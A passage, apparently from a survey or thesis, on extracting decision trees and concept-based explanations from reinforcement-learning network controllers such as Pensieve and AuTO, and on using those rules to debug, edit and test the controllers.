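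A dominant action also inflates fidelity. If a routing controller keeps the current split in 95% of steps, a tree with a single leaf, "keep the current split", has a fidelity of 95% but contains no information about when to change it. Similarly, *Cracking Open the Black Box*, a case study of Pensieve, found that the controller almost never uses two of its six bitrates, so a student could omit both and lose very little fidelity. ART's 99.9% fidelity may also be inflated, because the destination alone could have determined most choices on the switches tested.

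A simple precaution is to report the fidelity of always choosing the most common action, *B*, and the share of the remaining gap to 100% that the student closes, (*F* − *B*)/(1 − *B*), where *F* is the student's fidelity. If *B* is 95%, a tree with 96% fidelity closes only a fifth of the gap.

### Metis's trees for Pensieve and AuTO

Meng and colleagues' paper is one of the few that report both fidelity and performance for the same controllers. Their 200-leaf tree for Pensieve matched 84.3% of the neural network's decisions, and average viewing quality fell by less than 0.6%. Their 2,000-leaf tree for AuTO's long-flow agent matched 93.6% of decisions, and AuTO's performance fell by less than 2%.

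Nearly one in six of the Pensieve tree's decisions therefore differs from the teacher's, with almost no loss of performance. Many of these disagreements are probably between neighbouring bitrates when the buffer could absorb either. The errors were also small in size, which fits this explanation. Resampling may also have lowered the fidelity, because it trades agreement in unimportant states for agreement in critical ones.

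The trees' losses are small compared with the neural networks' gains over earlier methods, which were 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO. However, Meng and colleagues write that even a 1% improvement in viewing quality is significant to a large video provider, so by that standard a 0.6% loss is small but worth measuring.

The paper attributes AuTO's higher fidelity to the simpler logic of flow scheduling. Another possible reason is that AuTO's recorded states fall into a few clusters, as the paper mentions elsewhere, so a tree could score well by handling a few situations correctly. The score for always choosing the most common action would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not give it for either controller.

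Meng and colleagues also compared the trees with two established explanation methods. LIME fits a linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear formulas suited to time series. To make each method summarise a whole policy, the researchers divided the recorded states into between 1 and 50 clusters, fitted one model per cluster and repeated the experiment 100 times. LIME and LEMNA mispredicted the teacher's actions 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as the trees did, and their root-mean-square errors were 1.2 to 3.2 times as large.

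This supports using trees to summarize a policy. It is weaker evidence for using them to explain single decisions, which is what LIME was designed to do. With AuTO, LIME's results also diverged for the short-flow agent when there were five or more clusters, and LEMNA was unstable because of the bunched states.

The number of leaves had little effect on fidelity. Accuracy varied by no more than 10% across a range that the paper gives as 10 to 5,000 leaves in one place and 20 to 5,000 in another. Pensieve's tree stops growing at about 1,000 leaves, so the upper end of the range means little for it. A Pensieve tree with only 20 leaves still beat the best results of LIME and LEMNA, and it must have matched the teacher in roughly three quarters of decisions. AuTO's trees needed at least 200 leaves to beat the baselines reliably.

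Meng and colleagues report viewing quality only for the larger tree, so their experiments don't show how well a 20-leaf tree, which fits on one page, streams video. The smaller tree's fidelity is not enough to predict this, because losing another 8 to 10 percentage points of agreement could reduce viewing quality greatly or hardly at all.

### Whether anyone can read 2,000 leaves

A tree with 2,000 leaves contains 1,999 tests. At one minute per leaf, an engineer would need 33 hours to read it, and would then have to remember how the rules fit together. The 200-leaf Pensieve tree would take a little over three hours. Meng and colleagues print only the top four levels of that tree, which contain at most 15 tests, and use colour to show which bitrates lie below each test.

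Even attentive readers have trouble with long explanations. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) cites an earlier study in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from a longer explanation. *Beyond Interpretability* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an interpretable video-streaming tree and one that people can comprehend, and uses language models to explore the difference.

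Explaining one decision is much easier than understanding the whole policy, because the engineer follows a single route from the top of the tree to a leaf. A balanced tree of 2,000 leaves needs only 11 tests per decision. Even so, Patel and colleagues found such a route hard to interpret. They extracted a tree from Gelato, a newer reinforcement learner for live video, to find out why it had picked a low bitrate while the buffer was recovering. Pruning cut the tree from 195 decision nodes to 61, and the route through the pruned tree had seven tests, which mixed buffer levels, chunk sizes and upcoming video qualities from different moments. Each test is clear, but an engineer still has to work out what the seven have in common.

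A tree with 2,000 leaves is still useful. A program can search the leaves for any that send traffic over a particular link, and the tree runs faster than the neural network. But people can read only the tree's top levels and individual decisions.

### Trustee's compromise between fidelity, size and stability

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) wanted trees small enough for an expert to inspect in full. Their program, Trustee, extracts a tree from any model that returns an answer for a given input. They designed it to audit the model rather than replace it. Most of their tests concern classifiers that detect attacks or identify types of traffic.

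Trustee draws a random 30% of the data, labels it with the model's answers, and fits a tree to one part of it. It tests the tree on the rest, adds the rows that the tree got wrong to the data again, and repeats the process 50 times. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the ten branches that handle the most rows. It repeats the whole procedure until it has ten pruned trees, then returns the one that agrees most often with the others. Users can change these suggested settings.

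Like DAgger, Trustee adds the inputs that the tree got wrong to the training data, but it never puts the tree in control. The added rows come from the recorded data, so when the model being explained is a controller, they do not cover situations that the tree's mistakes would create.

Pruning by the number of rows lets users control the tree's size directly. Without this pruning, the tree for one attack classifier had 899 nodes. Cutting the tree for the anomaly detector Kitsune to three branches reduced fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94. At equal size, this method and cost-complexity pruning gave similar fidelity, so Jacobs and colleagues prefer their method mainly because users can choose the number of branches.

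Some researchers argue that rarely used branches often reflect accidents of the training data and that an auditor can usually ignore them. Ignoring them is riskier in routing, where the rule for a nearly full path may be among the least used.

Stability is the remaining concern, because two runs on different random samples give different trees. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the same classifier with the final selection step turned off. The trees mostly agreed, but a few matched the others in only about 80% of cases. If *d* is the share of inputs on which two models differ, then any two trees *E*₁ and *E*₂ extracted from the same teacher satisfy

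$$d(E_1,E_2)\le d(E_1,\pi^*)+d(E_2,\pi^*)$$

Two trees that each match the teacher 99% of the time can differ on at most 2% of inputs. If two trees differ on 20%, at least one of them has a fidelity of 90% or less. High fidelity therefore guarantees stable answers on the test data, but the rules can still vary because two trees can give the same answers while testing different input features.

### A perfect score for the wrong explanation

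Trustee analyzed a neural network that reads 784 bytes from each session to detect virtual private network (VPN) traffic. The model's published precision and recall were close to 100%. Trustee reproduced all of its decisions on the test data with three checks, each on a single byte.

None of the three bytes has anything to do with VPNs. The neural network appeared to have learned a difference in how the researchers had stored their files. All the ordinary samples in the training data began with an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN samples had none, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups. At position 49, for instance, a VPN sample had the code for its transport protocol and an ordinary sample had part of a hardware address.

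Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to look like ordinary traffic. The tree's logic would now misclassify all of these samples, but the neural network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.955 because the network could use other shortcuts in the nearby bytes. The score fell only when the researchers randomised the first 128 bytes. It dropped to 0.398, and the network did little better than chance.

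The tree correctly showed that the network relied on shortcuts, but it was wrong about which ones the network needed. Its fidelity was perfect on the recorded data but dropped sharply when three bytes changed. An engineer who trusted the fidelity score would have repaired those bytes and assumed the problem was solved.

Another classifier relied partly on long-lasting connections to recognise Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into leaking its memory. When the researchers ran 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after each leak, the classifier detected none.

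In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues extend the criticism to nine models from eight papers whose results they could reproduce. They conclude that none of the models is credible, which would require both working in new settings and making decisions that people understand. They trace every failure to the training data and add that the usual test cannot reveal such failures because its data come from the same source. The papers came from an informal search, so the result does not show how common the problem is. Pensieve is among the nine, but the evidence against it is weaker than in the VPN case because Jacobs and colleagues had listed only a potential problem with unfamiliar inputs.

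Routing data could contain shortcuts too. If the same link always fails at the same point in a simulator run, a controller might learn to reroute at that point without learning to recognise a failure.

Jacobs and colleagues also report a fidelity of 0.99 for Trustee's Pensieve tree, against 84.3% for Metis's, but the figures are not comparable because Trustee's is an F1 score, Metis's is accuracy, and the test states differ. The 0.99 may also come from an unpruned tree, as the Kitsune figure does. Neither figure shows which tree would give better video streaming.

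### Explaining decisions with concepts

Patel and colleagues' Agua is meant to avoid the trade-off between fidelity and size by explaining decisions with concepts such as "volatile network conditions" or "rapidly depleting buffer". Each concept may summarise many measurements taken at several times.

Agua uses two mappings. The concept mapping δ starts from the controller's internal features *h*(*s*), the numbers that its hidden layers compute from the state *s*. For each concept it estimates the probabilities that the concept's presence is low, medium or high. The output mapping then adds up these probabilities with fixed weights to predict the controller's action:

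$$\hat y=W^{\top}\delta(h(s))+b$$

Suppose the action "cut the sending rate" has a weight of 3 on a high level of "rapidly increasing latency" and −2 on a high level of "stable network conditions". If the concept mapping gives these levels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they contribute 2.7 and −0.2 to the action's score. The explanation is that the controller slowed down mainly because latency was rising.

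A language model helps produce the labelled examples needed to train the concept mapping. It proposes concepts based on a survey of the field and writes a short description of each recorded state. An expert can edit the concepts. Another program converts the descriptions and concepts into lists of numbers and measures their similarity, with values below 0.2 labelled low and values above 0.6 labelled high. Agua trains the concept mapping on these labels, then fits the output weights with a penalty that favours explanations with few concepts. It does not use the language model to explain decisions afterwards.

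Agua's main concept for Gelato's puzzling low bitrate was "extreme network degradation". The recorded data supported this, as the time to download a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three before improving to two. The buffer was therefore recovering faster than the network.

Patel and colleagues compared Agua's fidelity with Trustee's on three tasks.

| Task | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua |
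|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming (Gelato) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control (Aurora) | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| Attack detection | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The gap is modest except on congestion control, where Trustee's trees are nearly useless. Patel and colleagues see this as a limit of explanations based on individual measurements, but the data may be part of the cause. They collected 2,000 training examples for Aurora, and with Trustee's suggested settings each tree would be trained on only 600 of them. The pruned tree also did slightly better than the full one, which suggests that the full tree had overfitted its sample. Sharan and colleagues extracted rules from a policy trained like Aurora's, and these rules controlled congestion well using raw measurements. However, they could also use the slope of a recent series, which an ordinary tree cannot compute.

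Agua has a further advantage in this comparison because it starts from features that the controller has already computed to choose its action, while Trustee's trees start from the raw state. Much of the computation needed to predict the action is therefore done before Agua begins. Fitting a tree to the same internal features, or Agua to the raw state, would show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. The paper reports neither test.

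Varying the number of concepts shows that they limit what Agua can predict. With very few concepts, fidelity fell to about the level of always choosing the most common action, and it rose as the researchers added more. But fidelity would also rise if the added concepts had misleading names, because each one adds numbers from which to predict the action. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show whether the names matter.

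To check the labels, a person described only 16 video-streaming states in the same format as the language model. The five most prominent concepts matched in a little over 72% of cases. Agua's explanations were fairly stable, with close to 90% of the top five concepts unchanged after the researchers added 5% noise to the inputs.

Agua can explain the neural network but cannot replace it, because the network must keep running to supply the internal features Agua needs. An operator therefore gets none of the time or memory savings that a tree brings, and cannot change the controller by editing Agua's weights. The method also does not apply to controllers that lack such features, including decision trees.

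### Whether the concepts are complete

Niedermayer and colleagues, who warned that Agua's concepts may not cover everything a controller uses, propose a way to measure the gap. They treat each concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal features, and calculate how much of the features' variance lies along those directions:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{variance along the concept directions}}{\text{total variance of the features}}$$

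A score of 100% would mean that the concepts cover all the variation. Agua's 16 concepts for video scored 13.3%, its 8 for congestion control scored 8.7%, and its 10 for attack detection scored 12.7%.

These scores are low because a handful of directions cannot cover much of a space with 3,096 dimensions. The same number of random directions would cover only 0.3% to 0.5% on average, so the concepts do much better than chance. However, the space is unlikely to be Aurora's own, since Aurora as first published has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. It may instead come from the text descriptions that Agua uses in training. In that case, the score measures how well the concepts cover those descriptions and provides little evidence about the controller's reasoning.

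Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many dimensions and offer a second measure. They keep only the components with the most variance and find the largest share of the total variance they can keep while the concepts still explain essentially all of the variance kept. This share was 63.65% for video, 75.73% for congestion control and 57.95% for attack detection. (These values are from the paper's chart. The text gives 57.74% for video and 62.89% for attack detection, which seem to be swapped.) They describe the congestion-control concepts as substantially complete and the others as moderately complete.

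This measure is seriously flawed because even 8 concepts chosen at random will almost always explain everything in a space of 8 dimensions. In the same way, any two arrows that don't lie along the same line are enough to reach every point on a flat sheet. The score of 75.73% is therefore mostly the share of variance held by the 8 largest components, and it would hardly change if the concepts were irrelevant to congestion.

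Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance, as Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that signals a failed link is nearly constant because links seldom fail, so it contributes almost nothing to the variance. It could still determine where all the traffic goes when a link fails. A controller may also compute many features that vary a great deal but have no effect on its actions, in which case Agua could have high fidelity and a low completeness score.

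### Faithful surrogates that use different inputs

The VPN detector showed that a tree can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misdescribe the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen whenever inputs are correlated. Their proof resembles the earlier example of two agents, one reading utilisation and the other delay. It uses two inputs that always have the same value. The surrogate's outputs always match the model's, even though the model reads only one of these inputs and the surrogate reads the other.

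The same could happen in the two-path network, where the northern path can carry 10 Gbps and the southern path 5. Suppose the controller receives both demand and the time of day as inputs, and in the recorded traffic demand exceeds 8 Gbps every evening from six to ten and at no other time. The controller has learned to use the southern path between those hours. A tree could match all its decisions on this traffic with the rule "if demand exceeds 8 Gbps, use both paths", which would seem reasonable to an engineer. If a software update then pushes demand to 9 Gbps at noon, the controller leaves all of it on the northern path, which runs at 90% of capacity. The engineer can't tell why from the tree, because its rule calls for both paths.

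The correlation need not be perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a misleading surrogate with high fidelity exists as long as the other inputs can reconstruct the omitted one well enough. Here, the tree would still match nearly all of the controller's decisions even if the evening peak varied by a few minutes.

They also tested people's reactions, using a model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or reoffend. The model relied on race and gender, which the 41 law students who took part had said it should not use. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three surrogates.

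| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

The students trusted the model when the surrogate contained inputs they approved of, although the researchers had told them that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance. The researchers built the surrogates to mislead, but a surrogate for a network controller can mislead by accident. If demand and time of day predict the recorded actions equally well, CART has no basis for choosing the one the controller uses. The tree may then split on demand when the controller follows the clock, or make a sound controller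 look as if it follows the clock.

Patel and colleagues concede that the problem affects Agua, Trustee and Metis, since all three fit an explanation to a finished model. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest two remedies. The first is to let people explore several explanations of the same model. When six other students could ask how the model treated different groups, only one trusted it. The second is to look for causes by testing how the model's output changes when one input changes.

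Causal tests are easier for a network controller than for many other models, because an engineer can query it as often as necessary. A single query with a demand of 9 Gbps at noon would expose the controller's dependence on the clock. Jacobs and colleagues ran a similar test when they altered the three bytes. However, the engineer has to think of the right test, and some altered states could never occur in a real network, so a failure there may not matter.

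Another option is to run the surrogate instead of the neural network. The engineer then reads the same rules that direct the traffic, so the rules no longer need to describe the neural network's reasoning. They do need to perform well, including in conditions that the neural network never encountered. In the example, the tree would respond to the noon surge by using both paths, unlike the controller it was copied from.

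## Debugging and adjusting a controller through its extracted rules

An engineer who finds a fault in a controller can retrain the neural network, fit the tree again, edit a rule by hand or override individual decisions. Researchers have measured the results of all four. Only one of their tests concerns routing, where an operator has to move a flow to another path. The others come from video streaming, mobile networks, games and heating systems.

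### Redesigning Pensieve's neural network

Meng and colleagues found that the top two layers of Pensieve's tree divide the states into four branches by the bitrate of the previous chunk. Existing bitrate controllers do not make this split. They work mainly from the buffer level and the predicted throughput, which Pensieve's tree tests further down.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the previous bitrate should influence the neural network's decision more directly, so they connected that input straight to the output layer and retrained the network. Viewing quality on test traffic rose by 5.1% on average. The new network also needed 550,000 fewer training epochs to match the old one, which saved 23 hours on their machine. Mao and colleagues had reported that the original Pensieve performed 9.6% to 14.3% below the best result possible with full knowledge of the future. If the tests are comparable,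 the redesign closed between a third and a half of that gap.

The improved controller is still an unreadable neural network, and the tree only provided guidance for improving it. Engineers could have got the same guidance elsewhere. A year earlier, *Cracking Open the Black Box* had applied LIME to Pensieve and found that the previous bitrate had the most weight, at 38% of the total, followed by the buffer level at 18% and the latest throughput at 15%. The reward function also suggests that the previous bitrate matters, because it penalizes every bitrate change, and a controller cannot avoid changes without knowing its previous choice.

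Meng and colleagues do not report connecting a different input, such as the buffer level, to the output layer in the same way. If that had also raised quality by 5%, the gain would be due to the shortcut in the network, not to the tree's choice of input. A similar doubt applies to the feature ranking that Murcia and colleagues fed back into RSIR.

Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, found a less obvious fault in a version of Pensieve that also receives bandwidth forecasts. Its bandwidth input contained three past values, the current one and four forecasts, while its throughput input contained seven past values and the current one. The researchers turned each measurement into a symbol, such as "high and about to drop", and calculated how informative each symbol was about the chosen bitrate. The most informative bandwidth values were those one and two steps ahead, while the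 most informative throughput value was two steps in the past. In the version without forecasts, the most informative throughput value was more recent.

Jabbari and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned which positions in a list to use, not which times they stood for. Consistent with this, bandwidth two steps ahead and throughput two steps back are both sixth in their lists. The researchers then gave bandwidth, throughput and delay the same window, with seven past values, the current value and four forecasts. Compared with an agent without forecasts, the faulty version had raised the reward by 1.7% and the bitrate by 1.8%, while the redesigned version raised them by 3.4% and 9.0%. However, the redesign also added forecasts of throughput and delay and used a different forecasting model, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from aligning the lists.

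### Restoring two missing bitrates

Pensieve almost never picks two of its bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second (kbps). *Cracking Open the Black Box* had already shown this without a tree, by counting the controller's outputs.

Meng and colleagues tested Pensieve on a link fixed at 3,000 kbps, which delivers about 2,850 kbps of video, so the best policy is to choose the 2,850 kbps bitrate every time. Pensieve chose it in 0.4% of decisions and otherwise alternated between 1,850 kbps, which let the buffer fill, and 4,300 kbps, which drained it. Three hand-written controllers settled on 2,850 kbps. The extracted tree accurately reproduced Pensieve's alternation.

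The fault does limited harm because alternating keeps the average bitrate close to what the link can carry. The main loss is the penalty for changing quality. *Cracking Open the Black Box* measured the loss on links of many fixed speeds, on a scale where steady video at 2,850 kbps scores 2.85. The loss stayed below 0.15 throughout and was no worse near the missing bitrates than elsewhere. On a 1,300 kbps link in Meng and colleagues' tests, Pensieve scored 0.983, while three hand-written controllers scored 1.050, 0.904 and 0.803.

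The cause remains uncertain. Meng and colleagues propose that training kept reinforcing four actions that worked reasonably well until the agent abandoned the other two. They also suggest that Pensieve may not have encountered such conditions in training, but *Cracking Open the Black Box* found that the missing bitrates suited a large fraction of the training traces. The tree cannot show the cause because it describes only what the network does, not how the network was trained.

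Distillation does offer a quick repair. To fix the neural network, engineers would have to add a penalty to the reward and retrain for hours or days, without knowing whether this would change the agent's behavior. A tree is fitted to a table of recorded decisions, which they can edit. Meng and colleagues duplicated the rows containing rarely chosen bitrates until each of those bitrates made up about 1% of the table, then fitted the tree again. On traces from a 3G mobile network, the new tree's viewing quality was about 1% higher than the neural network's on average and 4% higher at the 75th percentile.

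A student can beat the teacher whose decisions it copies. Suppose 100 rows of the table reach the same leaf, and the engineers repeat each row with a missing bitrate ten times.

| Teacher's choice | Original rows | Rows after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,850 kbps | 50 | 50 |
| 2,850 kbps | 8 | 80 |
| 4,300 kbps | 42 | 42 |

The engineers judged that the teacher's few good examples deserved more weight. With that weight added, 2,850 kbps becomes the most common choice in the leaf and replaces 1,850 kbps as its action. The tree's fidelity falls, because it now disagrees with the teacher in 92 of the original 100 rows instead of 50. But if the link can carry 2,850 kbps, the tree makes the better choice in all of them, and performance rises.

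A student can also improve on its teacher by removing randomness. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, distilled a heating and cooling controller that, at the same moment of the same simulated day, could choose either the highest or the lowest temperature setting, each with a probability above 10%. They ran the controller repeatedly in each state and trained a tree on its most frequent choice. In simulations of two cities, the trees saved 149.6 and 71.8 kilowatt-hours a month compared with the building's standard controller, while the best earlier learned controller saved 129.6 and 32.5. Pensieve also draws each bitrate at random from its output probabilities, but most of its decisions are nearly certain, so a tree has less randomness to remove.

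Meng and colleagues report the repaired tree's quality on recorded traces but not its behaviour on the 3,000 kbps link, so it is unclear whether the alternation stopped. The method also needs at least a few good examples to repeat. If a routing controller never sends traffic over a certain link, its table has no rows with that choice.

### Choosing a new path for a flow

In routing, Meng and colleagues used mask values to help an operator reroute a flow, for example when its path has become too expensive. Suppose the flow follows the path *a* → *b* → *c* → *e*. One alternative leaves this path at *a* and another at *b*. The mask value is 0.85 for the path's use of the link from *a* to *b* and 0.40 for the link from *b* to *c*.

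Diverting a flow from its path at a link with a high mask value probably means giving up a valuable choice, whereas a low value suggests that another choice would have been nearly as good. Meng and colleagues therefore propose taking the alternative that diverges where the mask value is lower, which here is at *b*.

They tested the idea on NSFNet with 50 traffic samples, considering only alternatives at most one hop longer than the shortest path. They plotted 750 comparisons between two alternatives, for paths starting at four of the 14 nodes. In 72% of them, the path with the lower mask value at its exit also had the lower delay. Another 19% broke the rule but lay very close to the boundary, where either the delays or the mask values are almost equal. The paper does not define "very close". If every disagreement counts as a mistake, the rule was wrong in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for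 random guessing.

The 750 comparisons all come from one small network, with 15 for each traffic sample, and the same pairs of paths probably recur across samples. They therefore provide less evidence than 750 independent comparisons would.

The more serious omission is a comparison with simpler rules. Without a mask, an operator could choose the alternative with fewer hops, or the one whose busiest link has more spare capacity. Either rule might be right more than 72% of the time. The operator could also use RouteNet to predict the delays under each alternative, which takes two runs instead of a full mask search. RouteNet would also predict the effect on every other flow, which Meng and colleagues' test does not measure because it compares only the delays of the two alternative paths.

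The rule cannot help when both alternatives leave the old path at the same node, because they then share a mask value. This is normal in a two-layer data-centre network like ART's, where the first switch makes the only real choice. The rule also cannot help if the link from *a* to *b* is closed for maintenance, because the flow must then leave the old path at *a* regardless of the mask values.

### Steering a scheduler towards an operator's intent

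SymbXRL changes a controller's actions without changing the controller itself. Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SYMBXRL* on a scheduler for a mobile base station with many antennas. At each step the scheduler chooses which of seven users to serve together, and its reward combines throughput with fairness. Serving users from different groups at the same time can cause interference.

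The program translates states and actions into logical terms. For example, inc(throughput, Q4) means that throughput has risen and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. The program records which actions the agent took in each kind of state and what reward followed. An operator can state an intent in the same language, such as notSchedule(user 6). When the agent's choice would violate that intent, the program looks up similar past states in which the agent did not schedule user 6 and substitutes the action that earned the highest reward.

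Duttagupta and colleagues banned user 6 for about 500 steps. When they substituted complete sets of users that had worked before, the total reward rose above that of the unrestricted agent. The reward fell quickly when they instead deleted user 6 from each set the agent chose. Deleting a user leaves capacity unused.

Steering also raises the reward when there is no ban, by a median of 11.76% over ten test episodes. The gain during the ban may therefore have come from steering in general. Comparing steering with and without the ban would show how much the operator's ban reduced the reward. With steering, an agent trained for 68 episodes also matched an unsteered agent trained for 205, which saved nearly 14 hours of training.

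Duttagupta and colleagues report that Metis gained only 0.07% on the same task. Metis's tree is supposed to reproduce the agent's performance, and a change close to zero means that it did, so the result is a weak criticism of Metis.

Choosing actions by their immediate reward is risky for a routing operator. In the earlier two-path example, keeping the even split gave the best immediate reward, but changing to a two-to-one split was better in the long run. A program that looked up the best immediate reward would keep the even split forever. To avoid this, it would have to record the total reward that followed each action. Picking the single highest past reward also favours actions that happened to do well once.

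SIA, the later system from the same group, averages the recorded rewards to reduce the effect of luck. It also uses forecasts, and overrides the agent only if another action's average is better by a set margin. Jabbari and colleagues report a gain of 25.7% for a controller that divides radio capacity among types of traffic, compared with 1.8% for *EXPLORA* (2023), an earlier tool that also refines an agent's behaviour. They report a gain of 12.0% for the seven-user scheduler.

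SIA's procedure has two weaknesses. It assigns a reward of zero to any action with no record in the current kind of state, so it tends to replace unfamiliar actions even when they are good. It also considers one measurement at a time and stops at the first that justifies an override, so it could choose a replacement that suits the throughput forecast but suits the buffer forecast badly.

The same records can expose a badly designed reward. The seven-user scheduler most often gave all its capacity to the group with the best channels. This earned an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.80 when it gave that group 85%. These averages may come from different conditions, so the choice was not necessarily wrong. But Jabbari and colleagues traced the behaviour to a fairness index based on all the data sent since the start. If two users have each received 10 megabytes, sending one of them 10 more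 lowers the index from 1 to 0.9. Once each has received 1,000 megabytes, sending one of them 10 more lowers it only to 0.99998, so unfair scheduling barely reduces the reward. The paper does not report a test with a corrected reward.

### Editing a tree by hand

Editing the rules is more direct than steering, but the best measurements come from Atari games. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) converted trees into short Python programs. In *Seaquest*, a submarine should rescue divers, but the game's reward favours shooting enemies, so the extracted program rarely brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program, intended to send the submarine up once it had a diver. This raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. These figures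 don't show how the edit affected the rest of the game.

Kohler and colleagues repaired a shortcut in a *Pong* program by replacing the opponent's vertical position with the ball's in one of the program's six tests. The two positions have a correlation of 99.9%. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as the original, and it avoided the drop in performance that the original suffered when the opponent stood still after each return. A routing engineer could make the same kind of repair if a tree tested the time of day when it should test demand.

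People can edit a controller's extracted rules only if the inputs have plain meanings. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a cooking game in which the agent's decision tree uses 13 features, such as what each player is holding, so that end users can understand and change the tree.

A program can also find and edit faulty leaves automatically, which Bastani and colleagues had named as an open problem in 2018. An and colleagues listed the leaves that apply when a room is too cold and checked whether each sets a temperature above the current one. For rooms that are too warm, they checked whether each leaf sets a temperature below it. In the tree for Tucson, 88 of 1,646 leaves failed, and the program replaced their settings with the middle of the comfortable range. None of the 599 leaves in the tree for Pittsburgh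 failed. The researchers acknowledge that this repair ignores the risk of overshooting, so a room that was too cold may become too warm, at which point other leaves set the temperature.

### How one edit affects other rules

Overshooting has an equivalent in networks. Suppose paths A and B can each carry 10 Gbps, and 12 Gbps of traffic arrives in many short flows. A tree places each new flow as follows.

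| Utilisation of B | Utilisation of A | New flow goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | Under 95% | A |
| Under 30% | 95% or more | B |
| 30% or more | Any | A |

The last rule looks odd but fits the training data, in which B went above 30% only when A had just recovered from a failure. A was then empty, so it was the right choice.

In normal operation, A fills to 95%, and B carries the remaining 2.5 Gbps, or 25% of its capacity. The last rule never applies. The operator now wants to keep A at or below 80% to leave room for bursts, so they lower the threshold from 95% to 80%. This changes the action only when A is between 80% and 95% full and B is under 30%.

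The operator expects A to settle at 80% and B at 40%. But when B reaches 30%, the last rule, which the operator did not edit, starts sending new flows to A, however full it is. B stays at about 30% and A at about 90%, which is over the limit even though the edited rule works as written.

The fix here is to make the last rule also check A's utilisation. In a tree with hundreds of leaves, enforcing the limit in a final check outside the tree, like DeRAN's shield, is safer because it would catch a violation from any leaf. If more than 16 Gbps arrives, neither fix can keep both paths below 80%, and the operator has to decide which traffic to delay or refuse.

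The mathematics that Bastani and colleagues use for distillation also gives the effect of an edit. If π is the original tree and π′ the edited one, then

$$\text{change in total reward}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi'(s_t))-V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the states *s*ₜ come from running the edited tree. Each term is zero wherever the two trees choose the same action, so only visits to the edited region count. To study a limit instead of the reward, the operator can replace the reward with −1 for every step above 80%.

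The formula shows that it is easy to misjudge an edit by counting visits in old records or by using the neural teacher's Q-values. In the example, A normally sits at 95%, so the old records contain few of the states the edited tree is constantly in, where A is between 80% and 95% full. The Q-values are calculated as if the teacher made every later decision, so they may reflect a sensible response when B passes 30% that the tree doesn't make.

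Edits are much safer if a controller's actions do not affect its later states, as with CFR-RL on recorded traffic.

### Testing an edit before use

A quick check is to run the old and new trees on the same recorded states and list every decision that differs. This catches typing errors and edits that apply more widely than intended. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, suggest a more thorough version for neural networks, in which a solver searches a whole range of inputs for cases where two policies choose very different actions. They did not test this use. A solver is unnecessary for a single edited leaf, because the leaf's conditions define where the trees differ. A solver would be more useful for comparing an edited tree with the neural network it came from.

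Neither comparison shows what happens afterwards, so the operator also needs a simulation in which each tree controls the network. Both trees should run on the same traffic, so that any differences come from the edit. The simulator should measure delay and utilisation and count how often each leaf is used, so that the operator can compare these counts with the number of training rows behind each leaf. In the example, the last rule would go from deciding nothing in normal traffic to deciding a large share of cases, which would show the operator where the problem is. The runs should include failed links and sudden surges, since ordinary traffic may never trigger the rules that handle them.

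A controller's performance over a whole run matters more than its performance at a single step. An and colleagues estimated that their trees keep a comfortable room comfortable about 95% of the time, but they checked only one 15-minute step ahead. They argue that this is equivalent to checking a longer period, and it can find the same unsafe states, but it does not give the chance of a long run without a failure. If each step were independent, a 95% chance per step would leave only a 36% chance of no failures in 20 steps, or five hours.

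If the simulation shows that other leaves now perform badly, the operator can refit those leaves with another round of DAgger. The teacher does not account for the 80% limit, so it may recommend filling A. The operator should therefore exclude actions that break the limit and use the teacher's Q-values to choose among the rest. Those values are still based on the teacher ignoring the limit in later steps, so the refitted tree needs another simulation.

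A simulator may also be wrong. *Learning in situ* (2019), which describes a randomised experiment in video streaming, notes that reinforcement learning has difficulty with systems that are hard to simulate faithfully. It also reports that the developers of Pensieve tested a similar scheme on Facebook's video traffic and raised the bitrate by 1.6%. Detecting gains this small takes a lot of traffic. If the standard deviation of viewing quality across sessions equals its mean, an experiment needs about 157,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% improvement.

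Routing is harder to test this way, because two versions of a controller that share links affect each other's results. An operator could instead alternate the versions every hour, which would give each one 336 hours over four weeks. If the maximum utilisation varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the hours are independent, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points. Busy hours tend to come together, so a real trial would need to run longer. It would also test how the versions handle a link failure only if one happened during the trial.

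## Verification and operator trust

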